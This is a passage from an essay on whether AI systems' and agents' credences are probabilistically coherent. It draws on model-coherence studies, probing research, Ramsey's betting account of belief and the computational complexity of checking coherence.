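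The Predictor can answer a question directly or by way of intermediate statements. In one of Potash's test items, the question is whether a textile plant will close, and the evidence includes a report from a newspaper that may or may not be careful. A second component, the Explainer, can propose considering whether the newspaper is careful. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. Combining these gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. A coherent Predictor would also give 0.307 when asked directly, because the two routes must agree by the law of total probability, which follows from the axioms.

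Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to have no goals, so they forbid any training signal that rewards or selects it for the consequences of releasing its answers. The Predictor may still forecast those consequences. A separate program decides which answers to release, and it withholds any that the Predictor estimates would be too dangerous.

If the design worked, it would be an unusually clear case of coherence without an outcome-based reason. The Predictor would make no choices of its own, so none of its credences, whether about sand or medicine, would guide its choices. Training would still make both kinds more coherent, because departures from the posterior raise the penalty whatever the subject.

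Coherence also matters to the safety argument. To be dangerous in the way Bengio and colleagues have in mind, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way. If its stated explanations didn't support its conclusions, the probabilities would conflict and incur a penalty. A false probability is harder to maintain when it has to agree with a long chain of others.

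All this is an argument about a design, not an experimental result. Bengio and colleagues concede that in practice the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution". They compare its direct answers to fast, intuitive human thinking, which may be incoherent, and introduce the Explainer partly to improve on those answers. Their formal claims about accuracy concern what happens as computing power grows.

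For the digit of pi, the training target is 1 or 0, but the design doesn't assume that the Predictor can work out everything that follows from what it knows. It could reasonably keep giving each possible digit a probability of 0.1 until it had the computing power to do better. Logical induction, a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, addresses this kind of uncertainty.

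### Answering "60%" twice

Ordinary language models begin with a different kind of training, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. For each passage, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the last step of the calculation makes those probabilities sum to 1. The probabilities are always coherent in that sense, but they are about which token comes next in the text.

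Suppose a model has to continue two passages. In the first, the question is how likely it is that the number of grains is odd, and in the second, how likely it is that the number is not odd. For simplicity, we can treat each possible answer as one token.

| Next token | Probability after the first question | Probability after the second question |
|---|---|---|
| "60%" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "50%" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
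| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both columns sum to 1 and break no axiom. The model will still usually answer "60%" to both questions. Its answers about sand are incoherent, even though its expectations about what comes next in each passage are coherent.

Predicting text more accurately wouldn't necessarily make the answers coherent. If the people who wrote the training text answered "60%" to both questions 70% of the time, the table would be exactly right. Accuracy brings coherence only to the probabilities that training scores, and here training scores the 0.7 probability of the answer "60%", without regard to what "60%" means. Bengio and colleagues observe that when two people contradict each other, it is still true that each said what they said. Their design would therefore label most training text as a record of what somebody said and use separate statements for what is true.

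*Beyond Calibration* asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label was the right one for a text and, separately, whether it was not the right one. The paper compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of each reply, scaled to sum to 1. In 196 of 480 pairs of questions, the model favoured "no" both times. When the model instead had to state a probability for each answer, its errors mostly went the other way, with too much probability on "yes". The same model can therefore seem too doubtful or too credulous about the same pairs of statements, depending on how its probabilities are obtained.

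Imitating human writing may also make stated probabilities more coherent, to the extent that people who write down probabilities for a claim and its denial usually make them sum to 1.

### What training has done to stated probabilities

Andrews describes a 2023 study by Betz and Richardson in which self-training, where a model learns from its own output, improved the probabilistic coherence of language models that had been trained on synthetic data. Andrews also describes a 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues, who trained models on the predictions of a Bayesian program. The models became better at updating their beliefs, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

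Training in both studies aimed at good probabilistic reasoning. Improved coherence would be stronger evidence that coherence is a byproduct if the training aimed at something else. Andrews cites *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) as having found such an improvement. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on about 52,000 questions that other models had generated from news articles. Most of the questions asked for the name of a person or a place. The model gave its best guess and a probability that the guess was right. It earned a reward for a correct guess, plus a form of the Brier score. The researchers also used 2,000 yes-or-no questions, rewarded by the Brier score alone. No reward depended on whether two answers agreed.

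They then gave the model a published set of ten consistency checks on forecasts that reach as far ahead as 2028. The checks produce two measures of inconsistency, one called arbitrage and the other frequentist. The arbitrage measure depends on how much an adversary could be sure to gain by correcting the forecasts. The table gives the changes for some of the checks.

| Check | Arbitrage measure, before and after | Change | Frequentist measure, before and after | Change |
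|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" against A and B | 0.016, 0.004 | −75% | 0.063, 0.037 | −42% |
| A statement and something it implies | 0.010, 0.003 | −67% | 0.048, 0.029 | −39% |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.030, 0.020 | −33% | 0.157, 0.131 | −17% |
| "A or B" against A and B | 0.022, 0.019 | −12% | 0.094, 0.120 | +28% |
| A statement and its denial | 0.043, 0.063 | +46% | 0.198, 0.271 | +37% |
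| All ten checks together | 0.031, 0.026 | −15% | 0.172, 0.165 | −4% |

Overall, inconsistency fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on the other. These detailed results don't match the improvements of 44% and 19% claimed in the paper's main text. The model also became considerably worse at making its credences in a statement and its denial sum to 1, which matters more for the sand example. Training for accuracy seems to have improved some kinds of coherence while damaging the most basic kind.

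The 0.8 and 0.2 example shows that this is possible but doesn't explain why it happened. The reward may have contributed. Nearly all the questions asked for one best guess and the chance that it was right, so the model had little practice judging how likely something was not to happen. Chandak and colleagues report these checks for only one model before and after training, and another model might have changed differently.

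The model also became better calibrated outside forecasting, on tests of general knowledge and science, meaning that its stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right. Training could also improve the calibration of beliefs it never rewarded. But a model can become better calibrated without becoming more coherent. *Beyond Calibration* cites work in which reducing calibration errors left violations of the probability laws unchanged.

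### Tests of models without special training

Potash's October 2026 preprint tests how coherent leading models are without the kind of training LawZero proposes. For each item, the model receives some records and must give the probability of an event, both directly and by way of the law of total probability, as in the textile example. The preprint measures the gap between the two answers in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

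The table gives averages over the 90 main items, except that the error column uses a somewhat larger set of comparisons. The error is the distance, also measured in log-odds, between the direct answer and the correct probability.

| Model | Mean gap | Mean error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
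| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The two best models are within about two percentage points of coherence on average. This gives some support to the view that coherence is a byproduct, but doesn't prove it, because a developer could have rewarded consistent answers in training without saying so.

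Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which wrote by far the most, came third. The models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question put to the same model. Answers to the wording that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent than answers to the others.

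Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with a rank correlation between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash points out that part of this correlation is mechanical, because if a model's two answers to a question are 0.5 apart, they can't both be within 0.2 of the correct one. Accuracy limits incoherence in this way however the model produced its answers, so the correlation doesn't show that training for accuracy made the models coherent. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but Gemini's answers are much further from the truth.

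A model can give an incoherent answer even when it can supply all the information needed for a coherent one. In one test item, a laboratory charged some batteries slowly and others fast, and 132 of the 196 slowly charged batteries lasted well. But technicians had used slow charging mainly on batteries from an older production line, which did better under slow charging than the rest. Potash asked DeepSeek V4-Pro for the probability that a battery chosen at random from the whole set would last if charged slowly. The model answered 0.6735, the plain proportion among the slowly charged batteries, but the correct answer is 0.605. When asked separately, it correctly gave each production line's share of the batteries and the rates for each line, which together imply 0.605. If its other answers came from a single representation of the batteries, it did not use that representation here.

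The test is fairly small. Potash used only 83 comparisons to estimate how much of the incoherence persisted under rewording, so those estimates are rough. The models also ran at different reasoning settings. Many items gave their evidence in words, so part of the measured error may reflect what a model takes "usually" to mean. This ambiguity doesn't affect the measure of coherence, which compares a model's answers only with each other.

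Two other tests from autumn 2026 help to explain the results. *Beyond Calibration* tested Qwen3.8-27B with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the model often failed the simple check that Potash's models nearly always passed. The paper also tested Jev, a system trained for calibrated decisions, according to its developer. Jev's probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which was correct, summed to 1.14 on average. Its answers varied slightly when a question was repeated, but this variation could account for only about a fifth of its incoherence. So a system trained for good probabilities can still be systematically incoherent.

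Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) look at reasoning more directly in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They build Dutch books from a model's forecasts. For example, if the model assigns a higher probability to a film scoring at least 95% with critics than to it scoring at least 90%, somebody can bet against it and be certain of winning. The researchers ask models such questions both in separate conversations and within one. This matters because a model that has its first answer in context may adjust the second to fit, even if it would have answered differently in a fresh conversation.

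Filbry and colleagues also test whether models update their probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. Models without step-by-step reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule, the formula for such updates. Modern reasoning models could calculate the exact probabilities when told the starting probabilities and how the evidence worked. When they could also run code, they came close to the right probabilities even in cases with no exact solution.

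This need not conflict with Potash, which compared more reasoning with less in models that all reasoned to some degree. Those models also did almost perfectly on most items that stated every probability. Both results fit the idea that a model becomes coherent on problems it can turn into a calculation and remains less reliable when it has to judge the numbers itself. If so, much of the coherence comes from work the model does after it is asked, which leaves open whether its answers reveal a credence it already had.

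### An experiment to separate the views

None of these studies compares topics rewarded in training with topics that are never rewarded. A direct test would begin with identical copies of one model. Researchers would reward the first copy for accurate probabilities about weather and sport, scoring each answer separately. Its answers about sand, distant galaxies and similar topics would never affect its reward. The researchers would measure its coherence on these unrewarded topics before and after training.

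They would also need to train a second copy for just as long on something irrelevant, such as writing shorter answers, in case further training of any kind changes coherence. They could train a third copy with a penalty for inconsistency only on weather and sport. The table shows the expected change in coherence on the unrewarded subjects.

| What the researchers reward | If coherence spreads as a byproduct | If coherence improves only where it is rewarded |
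|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about weather and sport | It improves | No change |
| Shorter answers | No change | No change |
| Accuracy and consistency about weather and sport | It improves, probably by more | No change |

A further condition could test whether a model is more coherent when it expects its answer to be used. Before asking about sand, the researchers could tell the model that the answer will count towards a score, or that it won't. If the model is coherent only when it expects the answer to count, its coherence depends on expected outcomes after all. The claim that beliefs should be judged by their truth doesn't predict either result, because it is about how good a set of credences is, not which credences a machine will have.

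Invented worlds would be better for the main test than ordinary subjects, since a language model has already been trained on text about all ordinary subjects. Filbry and colleagues have a program that makes up classes of protein, with fictional names and randomly chosen probabilities, so that a model can't have already learned about them. Researchers could reward accuracy in only some of these worlds. They would also know the correct probabilities in the unrewarded worlds, so they could measure accuracy and coherence separately.

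If coherence and accuracy both improved in the unrewarded worlds, the gain in coherence might follow from the gain in accuracy. If only coherence improved, the model would have learned something more general about how probabilities fit together, and this would be better evidence that its credences about sand had also become coherent.

The researchers would have to ask related questions in separate conversations and in several wordings, and check sets of three possibilities as well as pairs, to catch a model that had merely learned to answer 0.5. They should also report each kind of check separately, because an average over all ten checks would have hidden that Chandak and colleagues' model got worse at the check that matters most for "odd" and "not odd".

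## The view that an unused credence has no definite value

Some philosophers hold that a state of mind counts as a belief, and as a belief of a particular strength, partly because of how it guides action. A credence that guides nothing might then have no definite value. These philosophers would deny that a model that answers "60%" to a question about sand had any number to report, and the model may have produced one only because somebody asked. If nothing about an agent makes its credences in a claim and its negation 0.6 and 0.6 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, the agent has no incoherence to repair, and its coherence doesn't need explaining either.

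### Belief as readiness to act

Ramsey's 1926 essay *Truth and Probability* contains the classic version of this idea. Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He rejected the view that it is the strength of a feeling that comes with the belief, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted.

In his example, a walker at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who could tell him which is right. Suppose the right road is worth 10 units more to him than the wrong one. If his credence in his chosen road is p, asking saves him an expected loss of 10(1 − p), so he should cross the fields only if he loses less than that by making the detour. If the largest loss he would accept from the detour is 4 units, then 10(1 − p) = 4, and his credence is 0.6.

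The walker has this credence even if the fields are empty, because Ramsey's claim is about what a belief would lead to in suitable circumstances. He compares a belief to arsenic, which is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, even if nobody ever does. Likewise, an agent that would pay up to 60 cents for either ticket on the sand has credences of 0.6 and 0.6, even if no bookmaker ever comes and the agent is certain that none will. On Ramsey's account, then, most idle credences are definite, and the incoherent ones are still incoherent. The account casts doubt only on a credence that no possible choice would draw on, such as the estimate that a machine stores where its planning routines can't read it.

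An engineer could connect anything to the planner, including the reading of the machine's internal clock, which isn't a belief about sand. So the fact that the estimate would guide choices if an engineer connected it to the planner doesn't show that it is a belief about sand. "Suitable circumstances" therefore can't include rewiring the agent, or at least not rewiring it freely.

It is also unclear what the stored number means. A figure of 0.6 next to "odd" in the machine's memory may stand for a probability of 0.6, or of about 0.65 if the machine stores log-odds, or it might measure how strongly the machine doubts the statement. Ordinarily one could find out by watching how the planner uses the figure. *Betting against the Zen Monk* makes the related point that whatever fixes a person's credence at 0.6 rather than 0.5 should also explain why 0.6 is the stronger belief. The link with preference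 does this, because a stronger belief in a proposition makes a bet on it more attractive. An account that left out action would need some other explanation of the scale.

Evidence could give an unused credence a definite value. If the stored figure rises when the machine learns something that favours "odd" and falls when it learns something that favours "not odd", the figure responds to evidence as a credence does, even though nothing uses it. This seems a reasonable ground for calling an unread estimate of tomorrow's rainfall a credence. It helps less with the sand, because hardly any evidence bears on whether the number of grains is odd, so the figure would rarely change, and it would still have no effect on anything else.

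### Reading credences off preferences

Representation theorems, of which Savage's is one, make the link with action exact by calculating an agent's credences from its preferences.

Ramsey begins by looking for a proposition that the agent doesn't care about in itself and regards as equally likely to be true or false. If the agent prefers outcome A to outcome B, but doesn't mind whether it gets A when the proposition is true and B when it is false or the reverse, then it regards the two possibilities as equally likely. An outcome that the agent likes as much as either of these gambles lies halfway in value between A and B. Ramsey repeats this procedure to build a scale of value, U, without knowing any of the agent's other credences.

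The scale then gives the rest of the credences. A ticket that pays a dollar if the number of grains is odd has the expected utility

U(ticket) = c(odd) × U($1) + c(not odd) × U($0).

If c(not odd) = 1 − c(odd), this rearranges to

c(odd) = (U(ticket) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0)).

So if the ticket lies three-fifths of the way from nothing to a dollar on the agent's scale, its credence in "odd" is 0.6.

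The rearrangement assumes the rule that the sand agent breaks, which matters because a scale of this kind has no natural zero. Suppose the agent has credences of 0.6 and 0.6. If nothing is worth 0 and a dollar is worth 1, the first formula gives the ticket a value of 0.6. Adding 10 to every value should change nothing, but the ticket is then worth 0.6 × 11 + 0.6 × 10 = 12.6, more than a guaranteed dollar, which is now worth 11. A theorem of this standard kind therefore yields either coherent credences or, if the agent's preferences don't meet its conditions, none at all.

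*Betting against the Zen Monk* notes that several alternatives to expected utility theory keep its basic structure but allow probabilities that don't add up in the usual way. Under such a theory, someone could assign credences of 0.6 and 0.6 to an agent that pays 60 cents for either ticket alone. But an agent that follows Hedden's rule pays only 50 cents when its credences are 0.6 and 0.6, and anyone inferring its credences from its choices would take them to be 0.5 and 0.5. So incoherence may be hard to pin down even in credences that the agent uses.

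A limited set of choices narrows a credence only to a range. Suppose the only tickets on "odd" that the agent could ever face cost 55 and 70 cents, and it would buy the first and decline the second. On the usual link between credences and prices, its credence in "odd" is somewhere between 0.55 and 0.70. If it could never face a choice about "not odd", 0.4 is as good a value for its credence in "not odd" as 0.6, and a coherent pair fits everything the agent would do. The two credences must be read as incoherent only if the agent's choices confine them to ranges from which no pair sums to 1. For example, if it would also buy a ticket on "not odd" for 48 cents, the two credences would sum to at least 1.03. If the agent could never face any choice about the sand, every pair of numbers from 0 to 1 fits equally well.

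Ramsey came to think less of the psychological interpretation. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility. On that reading, subjective probabilities are part of a theory of action, and the condition does not apply to a belief that plays no part in explaining anyone's actions.

### The monk who wants nothing

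Eriksson and Hájek's example of a Zen monk challenges this view. The monk looks across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2, but he is indifferent between all outcomes. Neither a dollar nor a ticket is worth more to him than nothing. U($1) − U($0) is therefore zero, and the formula for his credence becomes zero divided by zero. Yet he seems to have credences, and he seems plainly more confident in Everest than in K2. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that philosophers should take degrees of belief as a basic concept and stop trying to define them by preferences.

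One reply is that nobody could be so indifferent, since even a monk would rather see an end to suffering than get a kick in the shins. *Betting against the Zen Monk* instead accepts that the monk is conceivable, but argues that he is a counterexample only to the view that an agent's credences are nothing more than its preferences at the time. It doubts that many people have ever held that view.

Looser accounts of the link between belief and action can allow that the monk has beliefs. Levinstein describes functionalists as holding that beliefs make sense only insofar as they combine with desires to produce action. A functionalist can say that the monk's brain is in the kind of state that makes other people bet on Everest, but that his lack of desires keeps the state from having its normal effect. David Lewis similarly thought that a man whose pain has none of the usual effects is still in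 pain, because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in the rest of his species.

This reply can also support the claim that some machines' unused credences have definite values. Suppose a machine stores all its probabilities in one format, and its planner can read the ones about weather and traffic but not the one about sand. The sand estimate is the same kind of state as the estimates that guide action, so there is a good case for giving it the value that the format gives the others. But if the machine has a unique design and uses that format only for the sand, there are no normal cases to settle what the number means.

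The monk's opinions about the sand can be incoherent even if it makes no sense to ask whether his credence is 0.6 or 0.61. Suppose he is more confident that the number of grains is odd than that a certain coin will land heads, and also more confident that the number is not odd than that the coin won't land heads. No coherent credences fit both comparisons, because if "odd" has a higher credence than "heads", then the denial of "odd" must have a lower credence than the denial of "heads".

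The mountain example is convincing because the monk can see one of the mountains and the difference in confidence is large. It is less clear that he must have a definite opinion comparing sand with coins, since he might never have compared them.

### Credences about some questions only

Seth Yalcin has developed the idea that belief is relative to a question. A question divides the possibilities into its possible answers, and an agent has beliefs about those answers only if it distinguishes them. An example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker shows the appeal of this idea. William III of England may have believed that England could avoid war with France. This entails that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but it would be odd to say that William believed that, since he had no concept of nuclear war.

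On this view, an agent that has never distinguished an odd number of grains from an even one would have no credence in either. But an agent that does consider the question can still be incoherent across questions, even if its answers to each question are coherent on their own. Suppose a machine has credence 0.6 that the number is odd. Asked for the remainder when the number is divided by six, it gives each of the six possible remainders a credence of 1/6. The number is odd exactly when the remainder is 1, 3 or 5, so these credences imply a credence of 0.5 that it is odd.

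Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo relativize credences to tasks. They describe a single state of mind with a family of credence functions, one for each condition in which the agent has to choose. People often have information for one purpose but not for another. For example, someone may be able to spell "dreamt" at once but be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt". The sand agent could fit this pattern.

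| Task | Credence in "odd" | Credence in "not odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Price a ticket on "odd" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Price a ticket on "not odd" | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each row is coherent, but the agent still pays 60 cents for each ticket and loses 20 cents. The fault is that the rows for different tasks disagree, and making them agree would fix it. If the agent never does anything with the sand except price tickets, there may be no answer to which row gives its real credences, and an agent with no task that involves the sand has no row.

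This is an attractive description of people because they often give different answers to what is really the same question. But it makes incoherence depend on how one counts tasks. If pricing both tickets at once is a separate task with its own row, the agent might have credences of 0.5 and 0.5 for that task and avoid the loss.

### Four standards for belief in language models

Researchers can examine a language model's internal states directly. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether something in a model is enough like a belief to be called one. The paper focuses on representations of truth, which are internal patterns that represent a sentence as true, false, or likely to some degree, and that the model uses to determine what to write.

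The patterns consist of numbers. A model turns each token of a sentence into a long list of numbers and transforms the lists in a series of layers. Researchers can train a separate program, called a probe, to work out from some of these numbers alone whether the model treats the sentence as true.

All four standards come in degrees. The table applies them to a pattern that a probe decodes as 0.6 for "odd" and 0.6 for "not odd", and that has no effect on what the model writes.

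| Standard | What it requires | The sand pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The pattern matches the truth on questions where the model ought to know the answer | Impossible to check |
| Coherence | The pattern roughly obeys the probability axioms and survives rewording | Fails by 0.2 |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works for every subject | Could pass |
| Use | The model draws on the pattern, in the way suited to a belief, to produce its output | Fails |

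Herrmann and Levinstein's version of the sand example is the claim that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. No model could reasonably hold a firm belief about this, but one can still check whether its credences in "even" and "odd" add up to 1.

If the sand pattern stands alone, it represents truth so poorly that calling it a belief seems pointless. Herrmann and Levinstein say that, in general, an interpreter gains nothing by calling a model's representations beliefs if they represent truth poorly and their errors don't affect the model's performance. The pattern might instead be a trace of the sentence's wording or a leftover from training. It could still carry information, even if nothing uses it.

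The conclusion changes if the sand pattern belongs to a larger system. Suppose the same probe, reading the same part of the model, also decodes the model's credences about cities and medicines, and those readings are accurate and affect its answers. The standards apply to the representation as a whole, and people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, so there would be good reason to count the sand reading as a real but faulty credence. The same was true of the unread estimate in a machine that stores all its probabilities in one format.

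Herrmann and Levinstein chose their standards partly for usefulness. They acknowledge that many accounts of belief require no internal representation, and they include uniformity because people would struggle to work with a representation that changed from topic to topic. So the standards don't settle whether the sand pattern is a credence in some deeper sense. The standards also make it harder to find out whether models have coherent beliefs, because if a pattern must be fairly coherent to count as a belief, the patterns that count will be fairly coherent by definition.

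### What asking does to a credence

Asking a model for a credence puts that credence to use, because it then guides the model's reply. Ramsey saw a similar problem with bets. He wrote that offering someone a bet may change their opinion, just as introducing a charge to measure an electric field can disturb the field.

Economists try to get honest answers from people by paying them according to a strictly proper scoring rule. For example, someone who reports a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person with credence 0.6 in the proposition and 0.4 in its denial expects to earn the most by reporting 0.6. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this won't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it.

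Another problem is that the payment rewards honesty only if the agent is already coherent. Suppose an agent that does care about money has a credence of 0.6 in both "odd" and "not odd" and weighs each possible payment by the matching credence. It then chooses its report x for "odd" to maximize 0.6 × (1 − (1 − x)²) + 0.6 × (1 − x²). Because the two weights are equal, the best report is 0.5. The agent would report 0.5 for "not odd" as well, so its answers would look coherent.

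### What a probe can find

A probe avoids the need to ask for a probability, but the method of training it matters. Collin Burns and colleagues trained one in 2022 without telling it which sentences were true. For each statement and its denial, it had to produce two numbers, p and q, that made the following penalty small:

(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

The first part penalizes pairs that don't sum to 1. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. A pair of 0.6 and 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, while a pair of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.01.

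If such a probe returns numbers that sum to 1, that is because it was trained to find numbers with that property. The numbers therefore aren't evidence that the model's beliefs are coherent, or even that the probe has found beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that many other properties behave the same way under negation, including whether a sentence is true in some imaginary world and, roughly, whether most Westerners believe it.

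Training a probe on known truths has a different weakness. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" with high accuracy, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe that handles negation this badly could easily return 0.6 for both sand propositions even if nothing in the model corresponds to that conflict.

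Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) report the most direct recent test in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They examined 12 models with publicly available weights and 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, released between February 2024 and March 2025. They used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Some statements were true, some were false, and some were about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates, about which a model ought to suspend judgment.

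Dies and colleagues trained one probe to give each statement a probability of being true, false or neither, and a second to do the same for sentences of the form "Given x, P", which combine two of the statements. They then checked whether the readings for P, x and the combined sentence could all come from one set of probabilities. The test uses a logic with three truth values, so its four conditions differ somewhat from the axioms for "odd" and "not odd". One condition is that "Given x, P" can't be more likely to be true than P, because in this logic the combined sentence is true only when P is. Readings of 0.84 for the combined sentence and 0.80 for P would fail this condition.

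In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements met all four conditions exactly, but most of the failures were small. Dies and colleagues measured how far the nine probabilities for each pair would have to move, on a root-mean-square average, to become coherent.

| Subject | Typical distance from coherence | Models whose less stable beliefs moved more | Typical difference in movement |
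|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.015 | 10 of 12 | 0.011 |
| Uses of medicines | 0.052 | 10 of 12 | 0.026 |
| Word definitions | 0.062 | 10 of 12 | 0.022 |

The last two columns come from an experiment on the models' answers. Dies and colleagues call a belief stable if it keeps its support when the model considers it alongside other things it doesn't reject. "Oslo is in Norway" is less stable in a model that also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. They matched beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then challenged it three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" The less stable beliefs usually changed more, so the internal readings have some connection with what the models write. But the evidence for any one model is weak. Of the 36 combinations of model and subject, only 11 had a 95% confidence interval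 entirely above zero, and one had an interval entirely below it.

The small distances may reflect the probes' training rather than the coherence of the models' beliefs. The researchers trained both probes on the correct answers, using a truth table to work them out for the combined sentences. Two probes that always gave the right answer would pass the coherence test perfectly, whatever the model believed. The near-total failure of exact coherence is just as hard to interpret, since two separately trained probes will make slightly different errors, and a tiny error is enough to break a condition. The choice of probe also affects the result, and a simpler one found larger departures from coherence in the same models. In a related test, changing "x and P" to "P and x" changed the probability. Dies and colleagues describe the readings as estimates of how strongly a model's internal states support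 a statement, not as direct observations of its credences.

They didn't show that any of their statements was idle, and a probe alone couldn't show it. A trained probe returns numbers for any sentence, including one about sand on which the model has no opinion. To find out whether a reading matters, researchers have to change the model's internal numbers and see whether its output changes. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this by altering patterns that seemed to mark a statement as true and checking whether the model became worse at judging it.

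If researchers tried the same thing with the sand and nothing the model wrote ever changed, they would have good evidence that the reading was unused. But by the standard of use, the same result would count against calling the reading a credence. To show that a model has an incoherent credence it never uses, they would also have to show that the reading belongs to a system of representation that the model uses elsewhere.

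## What repair costs a reasoner with limited logic and computing power

An agent with a credence of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation can repair them with one subtraction, so even a saving of a thousandth of a cent might justify the effort. Most incoherence is much harder to find and remove. If coherence brings little or no benefit, whether it is worth having depends on how much computation it takes, which rises steeply with the number of related propositions.

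### Fifty deserts

A machine might have credences about whether the number of sand grains in each of fifty deserts is odd or even. Each number can be odd or even regardless of the others, so there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The machine's credences are coherent only if some assignment of probabilities to those combinations yields them all. A computer that examined a billion combinations a second would take 13 days to go through them, or 36 years if there were sixty deserts.

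Checking the credences two at a time is much quicker but misses some incoherence. Suppose the machine has credence 0.8 that the Sahara and the Gobi differ (one odd, the other even), 0.8 that the Gobi and the Kalahari differ, and 0.8 that the Sahara and the Kalahari differ. Any two of these credences are compatible. But if the Sahara differs from the Gobi and the Gobi differs from the Kalahari, the Sahara must match the Kalahari. At most two of the three claims can be true, so coherent credences in them sum to no more than 2. These sum to 2.4. Fifty deserts give 1,225 such claims, and a single conflict may involve a great many of them.

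Computer scientists call the general problem probabilistic satisfiability. The input is a list of logical formulas with a probability for each, and the task is to decide whether any distribution over combinations of truth values would produce those probabilities. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) notes that, by de Finetti's theorem, this amounts to deciding whether the probabilities are coherent.

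Checking coherence is NP-complete, and *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short argument for this. If 1,225 credences are coherent, a distribution over at most 1,226 of the quadrillion combinations is enough to prove it. Anyone can check such a distribution quickly, but finding one is hard. If every probability on the list is 1, the task becomes deciding whether the formulas can all be true together, which is itself NP-complete. A fast general method for checking coherence would therefore also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

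Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) showed in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that checking whether credences are coherent remains NP-complete even for some kinds of formula whose joint possibility a computer can check quickly. If the constraints combine conditional credences with different conditions, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

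These results concern the worst case. A computer can calculate Andrews's proposed Dutch book penalty in a reasonable amount of time, but the time grows with both the number of credences and the number of combinations. The calculation is practical for a test that a developer has built around twenty possible cases, but not for one with 2⁵⁰.

No amount of computing power is enough to satisfy the stronger versions of the certainty axiom, which require a credence of 1 in every logical truth. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. So no program can always determine whether a credence of 0.9 in a sentence violates that requirement.

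### A bookmaker who knows the digit

A bookmaker needs only addition to make a Dutch book against credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, but needs to know the remote digit of pi to make one against an agent who gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1. Suppose this agent will buy or sell, for 10 cents each, tickets that pay a dollar if their digit is correct. A bookmaker who sells the agent all ten tickets collects a dollar and pays out a dollar. To profit for certain, the bookmaker has to buy the ticket on the correct digit.

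The loss is certain in the sense that arithmetic allows no other outcome. But the agent loses because the other side knew more, just as it would lose to someone who had peeked at the top card of a pack. In the card case, the agent would not be irrational to give each suit a credence of 1/4 before the card is turned. An equally ignorant bookmaker cannot exploit the credence of 0.1, and losing to a better-informed one shows only that the calculation would have been useful if a bet was coming.

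Ian Hacking based a weaker standard on this sort of difference in 1967. The usual axioms cover every case that logic allows. Hacking proposed instead to count a proposition as possible for an agent if the agent doesn't know it to be false. He also denied that people automatically know what follows from their knowledge, since someone can know two premises and a rule that leads from them to a conclusion without ever having put them together. On this standard, the agent must be certain of what it knows and apply the addition rule to propositions that it knows can't both be true.

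The credence of 0.1 in the digit therefore passes Hacking's test until the agent does the calculation. The credences in the sand pair still fail, since any agent that understands the word "not" knows that exactly one of the two propositions is true. The three deserts are an intermediate case, because a machine passes until it notices that at most two of the three claims can be true.

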